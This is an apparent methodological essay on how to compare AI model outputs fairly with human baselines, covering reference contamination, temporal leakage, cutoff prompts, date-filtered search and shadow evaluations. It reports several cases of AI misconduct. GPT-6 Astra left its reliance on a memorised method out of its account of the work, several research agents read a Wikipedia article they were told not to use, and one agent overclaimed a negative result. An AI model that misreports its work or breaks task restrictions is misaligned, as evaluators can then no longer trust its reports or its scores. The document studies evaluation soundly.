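A model may have had access to the human text its output is compared with, or to later discussion of that text. This is called reference contamination, and it differs from newer knowledge, such as an extra fact about the market from news of a later merger. With access to the banker's report and the discussion of it, a model can reuse the report's structure, choice of firms and best arguments, and correct mistakes that readers pointed out, even if nothing in the market has changed.

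The risk depends on when the human text became available, so the evaluator needs the publication date as well as the information date. Suppose the banker stopped researching in June 2024 and the bank put the report online in August. A model whose training data ended in July may have slightly newer facts, but its training data cannot include the published report. A model trained on text up to December may have both newer facts and the report itself. If the bank never released the report, the later model would have only the newer facts.

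The two-by-two table cannot reveal this fault because it uses the same model in all four cells. A model that had memorised the original report could do better in every cell, including the two in which the dates match.

Ghosh and colleagues avoided the problem by giving up a direct comparison on the same papers. They measured how often human and AI reviewers criticise material in a paper's appendix. The human reviews were of papers from ICLR 2021 to 2024, and most were written before AI help with reviewing became common. Those papers and reviews had been public for years and had probably entered the models' training data, so the models reviewed new submissions to ICLR 2027. About 8% of the human reviewers' criticisms involved the appendix, compared with 62% of the models'.

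The two sides reviewed different papers from different years, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so the study can't show how a human and a model would differ on the same paper. The newer papers also had to have appendices of at least 15 pages, compared with 10 for the older ones, which gave the models more to criticise. The extra length probably does not explain most of the gap, because the older model GPT-5 drew less than 30% of its criticisms from the appendix when it reviewed recent papers under the same rule.

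In another case, contamination appeared while the researchers were still working. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that asks an AI agent to invent a method for training language models. The human reference is a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

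Before Epoch AI finished the write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention the method in its account of the work but had searched the starting code for the name. The agents had no internet access, so this knowledge must have come from training. Owen and Bye attribute Astra's score mostly to memorisation, so its lead over Sol is poor evidence that it is better at inventing methods. Contamination did not guarantee success, however. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments, and neither model fully matched the human result.

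The same reference was therefore a fair test for one generation of models but contaminated for the next. Evaluators who reuse a human baseline should check it for contamination with every new model, or use unpublished human work.

One way to check whether a model was trained on a text is to ask it, without search, about details it could not infer from the topic. In the comments on *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a LessWrong forum post, a researcher reported that one model's answers about a paper read like reasonable guesses, but that Claude Fable recalled a small detail from another of the researcher's papers about how a model wrote code. The post's author conceded that the post had given the wrong cutoff dates. A correct detail is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, while a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it wasn't.

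Searching the training data for exact copies can also miss contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines test questions that appear in training data with the same meaning but different wording. According to the online summary *soft contamination*, the researchers found such duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces programming questions they checked, and training on duplicates raised scores by up to 22 percentage points. A news story or blog post that paraphrases a human report could plausibly help a model in the same way.

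### Listing what changed between the two dates

Once the evaluator has both information dates, the next step is to list what changed in each subject between them and decide which changes would alter a good answer. The length of the gap matters less than what changed during it, since a guide to tenancy law can become wrong within a week, while a guide to long division may still be right after two years.

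Prior and colleagues developed a procedure of this kind for German law. They chose six federal laws, in areas such as tax, building and criminal procedure, from a website that keeps past versions of statutes with the dates each took effect. For questions about recent changes, they randomly picked a provision that had a new version after 1 November 2024 and paired it with the previous version. A language model then judged whether the change was substantive, meaning it altered someone's rights or duties, a requirement, a deadline, an amount or the responsible authority. If so, the model wrote a short case whose correct answer depended on the new version.

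In one case, a tenant objects to the end of a lease by email in February 2025, and the landlord replies that the objection needs a handwritten signature. The landlord would have been right until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. The researchers also wrote questions that require the old law. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to authorise it. The order was unlawful, because the rule that lets the police order such tests themselves took effect only that August. An author who knew only the newer rule would get this case wrong.

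Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed the 697 questions and answers from this process and accepted only 312. Some of the rejected questions rested on editorial changes that the language model had mistaken for substantive ones. Others rested on substantive changes to the law that did not alter the result of the case. Still others contained legal errors or combined several questions. An evaluator who relies on a language model to decide which changes matter should therefore expect many false alarms and have an expert check the model's choices.

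The same before-and-after test works outside law. For each change, the evaluator asks whether knowing about it would alter the correct answer to the task. The merger of the two delivery firms would alter a report on current competitors, but a new logo for one of them would not. If the task is only to explain how last-mile delivery works, even the merger may be irrelevant.

Each task then goes into one of three groups: nothing relevant changed, something relevant changed, or the evidence is unclear. A task is unclear if an important change falls inside the uncertain range for either side's date, such as the nine or so months between the tested and stated cutoffs of GPT-OSS-120B. Someone with access to current, dated sources should sort the tasks before judging starts and without seeing the model's answers, so that a change isn't called relevant just because the model mentioned it. Tasks in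 the first group can go to the judges with the original human text, provided the model has not read it. The others need matched dates or an updated human text before a win can count as evidence of better work.

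## Holding the model to the human author's date

One way to match the dates is to restrict the model to what the human author could have known. In the delivery example, a model running in late 2026 would have to write the report it could have written in June 2024. The model can still get information from after the intended date through its training data or pages it reads while working, a problem called temporal leakage.

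A prompt can instruct the model to ignore information from after the human author's date, but this relies on the model to comply, because later information is still available through web search and training. A date filter on web search blocks some of the later pages, and a frozen copy of the web blocks nearly all of them. Later knowledge from training is absent only if the training data stopped at the earlier date.

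### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

The cheapest restriction is an instruction such as "your memory ends on 31 December 2023". Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested two prompts of this kind on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with three sets of questions:

- The 675 factual questions ask about something that has since changed, such as who the US president is. With a cutoff in 2022, the model should answer Joe Biden.
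- The 303 semantic questions ask what a word means. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock and not a video app.
- The 689 counterfactual questions depend on a later event that they do not mention. With a cutoff of 2018, a model that has to give the year of the Tokyo Olympics should say 2020, because the pandemic had not yet moved them to 2021.

The researchers counted a success when the instruction changed the model's answer from the present-day one to the one that fit the earlier date. On average, the models succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic ones and only 19.2% of the counterfactual ones. The test for semantic questions was lenient, because a definition only had to move closer in meaning to the older one.

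Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never got far above 20%.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved on the plain instruction by having the model write a short statement before it answers. In Self-Recall, the model restates its cutoff. In Question-Recall, it gives relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. For the counterfactual questions, the table shows how often each model chose the answer that fits the cutoff.

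| Model | Instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate. The researchers suspect that such reasoning leads a model to bring up related facts from after the cutoff. The two recall steps helped every model here, but they helped less on the factual and semantic questions. On the factual questions, Llama and GPT-4o gained 10 to 12 points and gpt-oss-120b lost two. No model gained more than about four points on the semantic questions.

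These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same prompt and a similar measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the counterfactual questions in the first study and 57% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator can't assume that a published success rate will hold for other tasks.

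The same researchers also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events it could date correctly had ever occurred, with cutoffs set from zero to nine years before the event. With the instruction alone, the model correctly answered no in 74.9% of cases at nine years and 67.3% at zero. This drop is a problem for evaluators because the events that matter in a comparison with a recent human text are often only months past the cutoff. Adding the two recall steps raised average accuracy from 72.0% to 89.5%, and accuracy no longer fell as the cutoff got closer to the event.

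*Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured whether the model forecasts too well, which is harder to fake. It used the Brier score, which for *N* forecasts is (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², where *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability and *y*ᵢ is the outcome (1 or 0). A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and perfect forecasts give 0.

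The researchers gave nine models about 470 resolved questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done as well on questions that resolved before their training cutoffs as on equally hard ones that resolved afterwards. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains thousands of accounts of an election but only a few of a company's quarterly sales.

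One comparison in the study shows the leak clearly. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Only DeepSeek's training data covered that quarter. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

### Why withholding a fact differs from not using it

Telling a model to write as of June 2024 does not remove what it learned in training about later events. If someone asks it whether the two delivery firms have merged, it can compare the merger date with the assigned cutoff and answer no. A request for a market report is harder because it doesn't mention the merger. The model has to notice every choice that knowing about the merger could influence and work out what an author would have written without that knowledge.

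The model might omit the merger but still write a page about the smaller firm's debts, which later forced the sale. Someone could have written every sentence on that page in June 2024. A judge would credit the model with foresight, although it selected those old facts using later information about which ones mattered.

The forecasting study found signs of this. Under the cutoff instruction, more than 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet the forecasts remained too accurate. For example, a Gemini model was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its reasoning noted that such ceasefires are rare and suggested a starting point of 10% to 20%, but its forecast was 4%. There was no ceasefire. Something other than later knowledge may have lowered the forecast, but the written reasoning alone isn't enough to tell.

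Models trained for reasoning had the cleanest text in this study but also the largest unexplained advantage, 0.097 in Brier score compared with 0.067 for the others. This seems to contradict their good results on the counterfactual questions. A likely explanation is that the Olympics question has an obvious answer for someone in 2018. A model that reasons well can infer 2020 from the Games' four-year cycle, even though its training data covers the pandemic. There is no such obvious answer to reconstruct when a model makes a forecast or structures a market report.

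Gao and colleagues also mention the simpler problem that some training text is undated, so a model may be unable to identify which of its facts are too recent.

A cutoff instruction is still worth adding because it takes almost no effort and removes many of the obvious later facts. But it isn't enough to support a claim that the model and the human author had the same information. All three studies used short answers or probabilities, and later knowledge can enter a long report in many more places.

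### Date filters on web search

When a model can search the web, evaluators often restrict its results with a date filter, such as Google's "before:" operator. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using resolved questions from Metaculus. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages with the filter set to the day the question opened. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

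| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page that gives a major clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On 134 pages that people also scored, the model gave the same score 76% of the time, and most disagreements were by one step. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but not by enough to rescue the filters. The researchers describe four ways in which later information got through:

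- The site had updated the page. A question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, which by then listed launches up to 2023.
- Newer material surrounded an old article. For the same question, the filter returned an article from 2016 whose text was harmless, but a "related articles" box beside it described a launch in December 2023.
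- Something was missing. A question from October 2021 asked whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024. One result was a CNN timeline of relations between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, with no war in it.
- The page carried a wrong date. For a question from 2021 about new members of NATO, one page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

The last case shows why a second check of the page's own date does not solve the problem. The missing war is worse because searching the timeline for later facts would not have turned up a sentence to remove.

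El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer. Leak-free pages barely improved its Brier score, from 0.244 with no pages to 0.242, while pages that gave a major clue or the answer improved it to 0.108. The effect over all questions would be smaller, since the researchers chose ones where the answer had leaked.

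Date filters work less well for older cutoffs. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. A fixed human baseline therefore becomes harder to match with date filters each year an evaluator keeps using it.

A more careful approach is to have a language model read each page before the agent sees it. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for 61 past questions in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*. Their filter removes a page if it carries a later date or reveals the answer. It caught pages like Yahoo Finance's table of past share prices, which has an old address and date but always includes prices up to the present. With the filter on, the scores of five models fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100, and GPT-5.4's fell from 64 to 33.

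Some of that fall could come from losing legitimate evidence. The filter has access to the correct answer, so it can remove an early article that merely predicted it. However, scores under the filter correlated strongly with the same systems' scores on live questions, which suggests that most of what the filter removed was leakage.

A market report has no single answer to hide, so a filter that checks only dates suits it better. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes one built for the forecasting benchmark FABench. Its reviewer, also a language model, is given neither the question nor the answer. It removes related-article boxes, checks whether the rest was public before the chosen date, and withholds the whole page if the timing remains unclear. The system replaces Wikipedia pages with their last version before that date. It also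 discards the search engine's titles and snippets, which are generated at the time of the search.

The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When the researchers had it re-examine 3,087 pages with more effort, it reached the same decision on 95.7%. Only 14 pages that had passed the first time turned out to contain later information. Both rounds used the same kind of reviewer, so this test would miss any leak that such reviewers tend to overlook.

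### Frozen snapshots and fixed collections

Searching only pages saved before the chosen date is safer, because a saved page cannot gain a new paragraph or sidebar. *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays world events day by day, uses 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources, published between January 2023 and March 2026. An agent can read an article only once the simulated date has reached its publication date, and it has no other access to the web. FABench combines its filtered live search with an archive of about 20.1 million news pages and 684 dated Wikipedia articles.

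Such collections can still leak later information through the order of search results. A live search engine ranks pages partly by how prominent they are now. If a small company became famous in 2025, an obscure article about it from 2023 may rise to the top, and the agent learns that the company is worth attention. Some systems keep the order of live Google results and drop every page outside their archive, which leaves this clue in place. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the archive with word statistics from documents that predate the cutoff. Their search also returns the same results every time, so another evaluator can repeat the run.

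*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks from Mercor, tested a commercial snapshot of the web more thoroughly than most. The snapshot service returned none of 1,100 items created after the researchers' cutoffs. Three of 300 search sessions for research papers, and one of 300 for code libraries, returned something too recent or impossible to date. But the snapshot slightly favoured papers and software packages that later became prominent, about as much as live search does.

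The researchers also had a model forecast 150 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. With the snapshot, the model did as well as the market price on the cutoff date. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score, probably because the filter let through information that bettors could not have had at the time.

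A collection can only return what its makers saved. The banker may have used trade reports behind a paywall or called the firms directly, and an archive of public news contains neither. A model that loses under these conditions may have had worse sources rather than worse judgement. For some tasks, search hardly matters. Cole and colleagues ran five models on all 26 tasks with and without search, and the average difference in score was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they told two of the models to research prior work first, scores on five of the tasks did not change. An evaluator with tasks like these can switch search off, but doing so would make a market report much worse.

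A web snapshot limits what a model can look up, but not what it learned in training. A snapshot from June 2024 gives a model roughly the same information as the banker had if its training data ended in January 2024, but not if the data ran into 2026. Wang and colleagues therefore set all their questions on 1 July 2026, after the pretraining cutoffs of every model they tested. Evaluators with an older human text can do this only by testing an older model.

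### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date has "no posterior knowledge to suppress", as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish texts from before 1918, puts it. Much of the work on such models comes from finance, where researchers want to test trading predictions with models that weren't trained on text about what happened next. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, on the text available at successive points in time. *DatedGPT* (2026) offers twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024.

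The DatedGPT models match others of their size, but they have only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and each was trained on about 100 billion word fragments. They are much too small to stand in for the models that evaluators usually want to compare with professionals. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes a version of ChronoGPT that follows instructions, acknowledges that the date limit lowers performance compared with current models.

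The loss is greater for models trained on text from the distant past. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with other models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing scores about 25% on either test.

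| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some HellaSwag questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compared their model with a twin that used the same design and amount of computing but was trained on the modern web. The twin did better overall, but its lead on knowledge questions roughly halved once they removed those that made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar on language and arithmetic.

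Poor scans explain some of the rest. In tests by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on machine-read scans of old pages performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A model with a 2024 cutoff would not have this problem, because its sources are already digital. But training one is expensive, and an outside evaluator can't retrain GPT-5.5 on text from before June 2024.

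Even these models contain some information from after their cutoff dates. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other series that began before 1913 but continued for decades, with every volume listed in the library catalogue under the year of the first.

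Later influence can also return when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade Talkie's answers, and after this training the earlier version answered in lists, like a modern web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a few common words such as "the". This rule keeps out modern vocabulary but may also have limited the model. It lost slightly more than half of its comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model that learned from freely written modern answers.

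Dated models are best used indirectly in a comparison with professionals. An evaluator can run a dated model and an ordinary one of similar size on the same tasks to see how much later knowledge helps. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* suggests this comparison for a wide range of prediction tasks. The size of the advantage depends on the application. In predicting stock returns from news, later knowledge gave only a modest advantage in the work of He and colleagues, while *DatedGPT* reports a statistically significant one. Neither result measures how much later knowledge helps with a market report, but an evaluator could have the same pair of models write one to find out.

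### Checking the restriction

Whatever the method, the evaluator should test it before using the restricted outputs. The simplest test is to ask the restricted model about events after the human author's date, with the same prompt and tools as in the real task. The evaluator can reuse the dated questions that were used to find the model's cutoff. These need to include events from before the author's date, because a failure to recall later events is only informative if the model can recall earlier ones. Luo and colleagues tested several models on 1,744 historical events. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 gave no fully correct answers about events before or after its cutoff. Talkie fully recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none after it, which is better evidence that the restriction works.

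Passing this event test still doesn't prove that a model lacks later knowledge. Talkie's makers acknowledge that it has some knowledge of the Second World War, but the test did not reveal this under the strict scoring. Some of the questions should therefore be indirect, like the one about the Olympics, so that the model can't pass just by declining to discuss anything recent.

The second test is to scan the finished texts for later facts, starting with the list of relevant changes between the two dates. For the delivery report, a reader would look for the merged company's name and any prices, laws or products introduced after June 2024. The saved search results need the same scan, because a leak is easier to find in the original page than in the model's rewording. Deleting a sentence that contains a later fact is not enough, because that fact may have shaped the rest of the report.

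A clean scan cannot rule out the hidden advantage that the forecasting study measured. To look for it, the evaluator can give the restricted model questions that resolved between the human's date and today, and compare its Brier score with that of forecasts people made at the time. Wang and colleagues ran a basic version of this test with search off. Their best model scored about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. They concluded that none of the models appeared to know the outcomes; a much better score would have suggested that one did.

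The restriction could still make the reports worse for reasons unrelated to dates. A long cutoff instruction may make the model cautious, and a filter may slow its research or return awkward extracts. The evaluator can measure this effect by running the same procedure with today's date as the cutoff, both in the prompt and in the filter or snapshot. This excludes nothing, so the reports should be as good as the unrestricted model's.

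Suppose that the unrestricted model wins 68% of its comparisons with the banker's original text, as in the earlier example, but only 63% under the procedure with today's date. The procedure then lowers its lead in log-odds by 0.22, from 0.75 to 0.53. Adding this back to the date-limited model's lead of 0.20 gives a corrected lead of about 0.42, or a win rate of 60%, and reduces the value of newer information from 0.55 to 0.33. This correction assumes that the procedure lowers the lead by the same amount at both dates.

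That assumption may fail. A filter set to today's date would withhold almost no pages, whereas FABench's reviewer withheld about one in six, including legitimate pages that it could not date. The evaluator can imitate some of this loss by withholding a similar share of pages at random. A model told today's date also has no newer knowledge to suppress, so the test doesn't measure any harm caused by trying to suppress it.

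Evaluators can test whether the restriction itself lowers quality by using tasks in which nothing relevant has changed since the earlier date. They apply the restriction with the real earlier date and compare the results with unrestricted ones. The model loses no information that it needs, so a fall in quality must come mainly from the procedure. For example, if a model writes a worse guide to long division when its cutoff is June 2024, the procedure is mainly responsible, because long division has not changed since then.

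Evaluators need to test for both leakage and damage because leakage raises the date-limited model's win rate, while damage lowers it. If they have ruled out damage, a win rate with some leakage is still useful as an upper limit on what the model would achieve with the human's information. If both faults may be present, the true win rate could be higher or lower than the measured one, and updating the human text is likely to give a clearer answer.

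## Using newer or updated human texts

An evaluator can instead leave the model unrestricted and use human texts with a later information date. They can collect human texts as recent as the model's, borrow human work before it is published, or pay someone to update an old text. These methods avoid the leaks and damage that come with holding a model to an earlier date, but they have other drawbacks and uncertainties.

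### Recent Wikipedia articles

Wikipedia is a convenient source of recent human writing because volunteers start new articles every day and the site records when each one was created. In *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues gathered all the new articles from 1 March to 1 December 2025. They kept the 304 that had passed review as Good Articles, a grade for articles that are well written, verifiable, broad in coverage and neutral, among other things. From these they chose 100 with many references and a detailed structure, across 15 subject areas.

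The researchers downloaded the Wikipedia pages on 15 December and collected the AI articles between 15 and 19 December. The AI systems were deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. They were instructed not to use Wikipedia.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each AI article with the human one on 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines (21 on style, 10 on neutrality and 8 on coverage). It had to pick a winner on every criterion. An agent's writing score is the percentage of criteria it won, and 50% would mean it matched the human articles. People also judged ten pairs of articles, and Gemini agreed with them on about 84% of the criteria.

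To measure facts separately, the researchers had another model list the facts in each Wikipedia article and check how many the AI article also contained. The table covers five of the eleven systems and includes the share of each system's statements that cited the forbidden Wikipedia article.

| Agent | Writing criteria won | Wikipedia facts covered | Statements citing the forbidden article |
|---|---|---|---|
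| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 58.33% | 28.83% | 23.35% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.62% | 20.96% | 0.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 35.18% | 30.76% | 14.74% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.08% | 25.12% | 0.83% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.38% | 29.21% | 33.77% |

The best writing score (58.33%) and the best fact coverage (30.76%) came from different systems. Both systems are agents from late 2025, and today's models would probably do better. The researchers conclude that the agents are far behind human editors. The fact coverage and most of the writing scores support this, but two agents won more than half of the writing criteria. Winning 58% of the criteria does not mean that 58% of readers would prefer the whole article, because every criterion counts equally and more than half concern style. Gemini 3 Pro won only 46% on neutrality.

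The coverage score is useful to an evaluator who is worried that an agent has newer information, because it counts only facts in the human article and the agent gains nothing by adding later ones. However, two good articles on the same subject can include different details, so a score well below 100% does not always mean that the agent failed to find something.

### What close collection dates settle

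The researchers collected the human texts and the agents' outputs within five days, so no agent could report events from more than four days after the researchers saved the human text. They also chose articles newer than the knowledge cutoffs of the main models at the time, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

But the information in a human-written article is only as recent as the last edit that changed a fact, which may be well before the download. The gap cannot be much more than nine months for any of these articles, since the oldest dates from March, and for many subjects nothing important will have changed.

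Close dates also don't stop an agent with search from finding the human article itself, which is a form of reference contamination. Several agents did so despite the ban. Wang, Xu and colleagues removed statements that cited the article before they calculated fact coverage, but the writing scores still include any benefit from reading it. A good writing score did not require reading the article, since the GPT-5 agent almost never cited it and still won 53.62% of the criteria.

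The correction for fact coverage may also be incomplete. Even after the researchers removed statements that cited the forbidden article, the three agents that had cited it most often had the highest coverage. Perhaps these agents searched more thoroughly, but an agent that has read the article can also use it to choose which facts to look for, and can cite the article's sources instead of the article.

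Blocking the page in the search tool is safer than asking the agent not to read it. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) excluded the human article from the search results of STORM, their AI writing system, when using FreshWiki, an earlier dataset of the same kind. To build FreshWiki, they took the 100 most-edited Wikipedia pages for each month from February 2022 to September 2023, looking for articles that editors had created or very heavily edited after the models' training cutoffs. They kept those that an automatic rating system placed in Wikipedia's B class or higher.

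The FreshWiki evaluation scores an AI article by how much of the human article's wording and how many of its names and headings it shares, and does not produce a win rate. STORM's articles contained about 14% of the names in the human articles. FreshWiki uses recent articles to prevent models from reciting memorised text, but this alone does not match the dates of the AI and human articles if an agent searches the web long after the human article's last edit.

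*RAPID* (2025) introduced FreshWiki-2024, a later version of FreshWiki made from entries that editors had revised during 2024. A revision date is weaker evidence of recent content than a creation date, because an article from 2015 with one sentence added in 2024 also has a 2024 revision date. The evaluator should check how much of the text is new.

A benchmark of recent human texts soon becomes outdated unless new ones are added. The pages that Wang, Xu and colleagues saved are now a year old, and the researchers plan to keep adding new articles.

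### Shadow evaluations

An evaluator can rule out reference contamination by using human work that is not yet public. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without access to it.

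Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether the stable patterns in a language model's behaviour can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The human authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

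Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers intervened three times. They fixed a software bug, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for clearer rewrites of the finished papers.

The researchers graded the agents' papers as they would for a conference, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on traits got 2 and the paper on detection got 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their more ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The detection agent tried a few kinds of detector, failed, and concluded that no detector of the kind it sought could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". When the researchers repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software,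 many of the same problems appeared.

Older information cannot explain these failures, because the agents worked after the authors had submitted their papers and could read the same published research. The agents had much less time than the authors, who had spent months on their questions. But both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused, and the researchers doubt that more time would have changed the result.

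Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at research of this kind. The graders, who were coauthors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been hard on a different approach. A separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance, which is some evidence that prejudice did not decide the outcome. However, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this reviewer had no good papers to judge, so it might have rejected any paper.

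Nobody graded the human papers alongside the agents' papers in this kind of shadow evaluation, so it is not a pairwise comparison. An evaluator who wants a win rate could give both papers, anonymized, to outside experts who have seen neither. This would also keep the authors' attachment to their own methods from affecting the grades, although the outside experts would know the question less well.

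For the second round of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, ten researchers each contributed a problem they had solved but not published (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). In June 2026, thirty independent mathematicians checked the answers of four AI systems, and the best system solved six of the ten problems. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) describes the grading as blind, with four grades from "essentially flawless" to rejected. Hiding the systems' names prevents graders from favouring one of them, but graders who know that every answer comes from an AI may still be biased for or against AI in general. Mixing in the human proofs would reduce this bias.

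*First Proof* (2026) explains that the organisers of the first round, in February, put the human answers online in encrypted form and promised to release them on a fixed date. This is a simple way to prove that a human text existed before the test while preventing any model from reading it. After the release, models can read the text like any other public text. The same is true of the paper on traits from the shadow evaluation, which is now public.

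### Who should update an old text, and how much

Evaluators who already have a frozen human baseline may prefer to update it. But an author who reopens a two-year-old report can also fix faults unrelated to its age. The evaluator therefore needs rules about who makes the update and what they may change.

Survey articles, which summarise the research on a topic, offer a useful model. Fok, Siu and Weld (2025), in *Toward Living Narrative Reviews*, interviewed 11 authors of computing surveys about how they would bring their work up to date. The authors described three kinds of update:

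- Empirical updates change the evidence, such as figures, tables and examples. In the report on delivery firms, this would include new market shares.
- Structural updates change how the text is organised. The banker might combine the sections on the two firms that have merged.
- Interpretative updates change the conclusions, such as which firm is best placed to grow.

The original author is usually the best person to update the text. The survey team said they would try to reunite for an update and reuse their search terms, categories and rules for selecting papers, partly to keep the new version consistent with the old one. Many of their decisions had relied on experience and were not in the published survey, so a newcomer would have to guess at them. If the banker is unavailable, a colleague with similar experience and access to the original notes is the next best choice. A more senior analyst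 might produce a better report, but the comparison would then involve a different writer as well as a later date.

The author should edit the text only to reflect the list of relevant changes between the two information dates. They may correct or add any fact that a listed change affects, reorganise a section if the change makes the old structure wrong, and revise a conclusion that depended on the old fact. Everything else should stay as it was, including clumsy sentences and mistakes the author could have avoided at the time. The author should record which listed change justifies each edit, and a second person should reverse any edit that no listed change justifies. Neither person should see the model's report before the update is finished.

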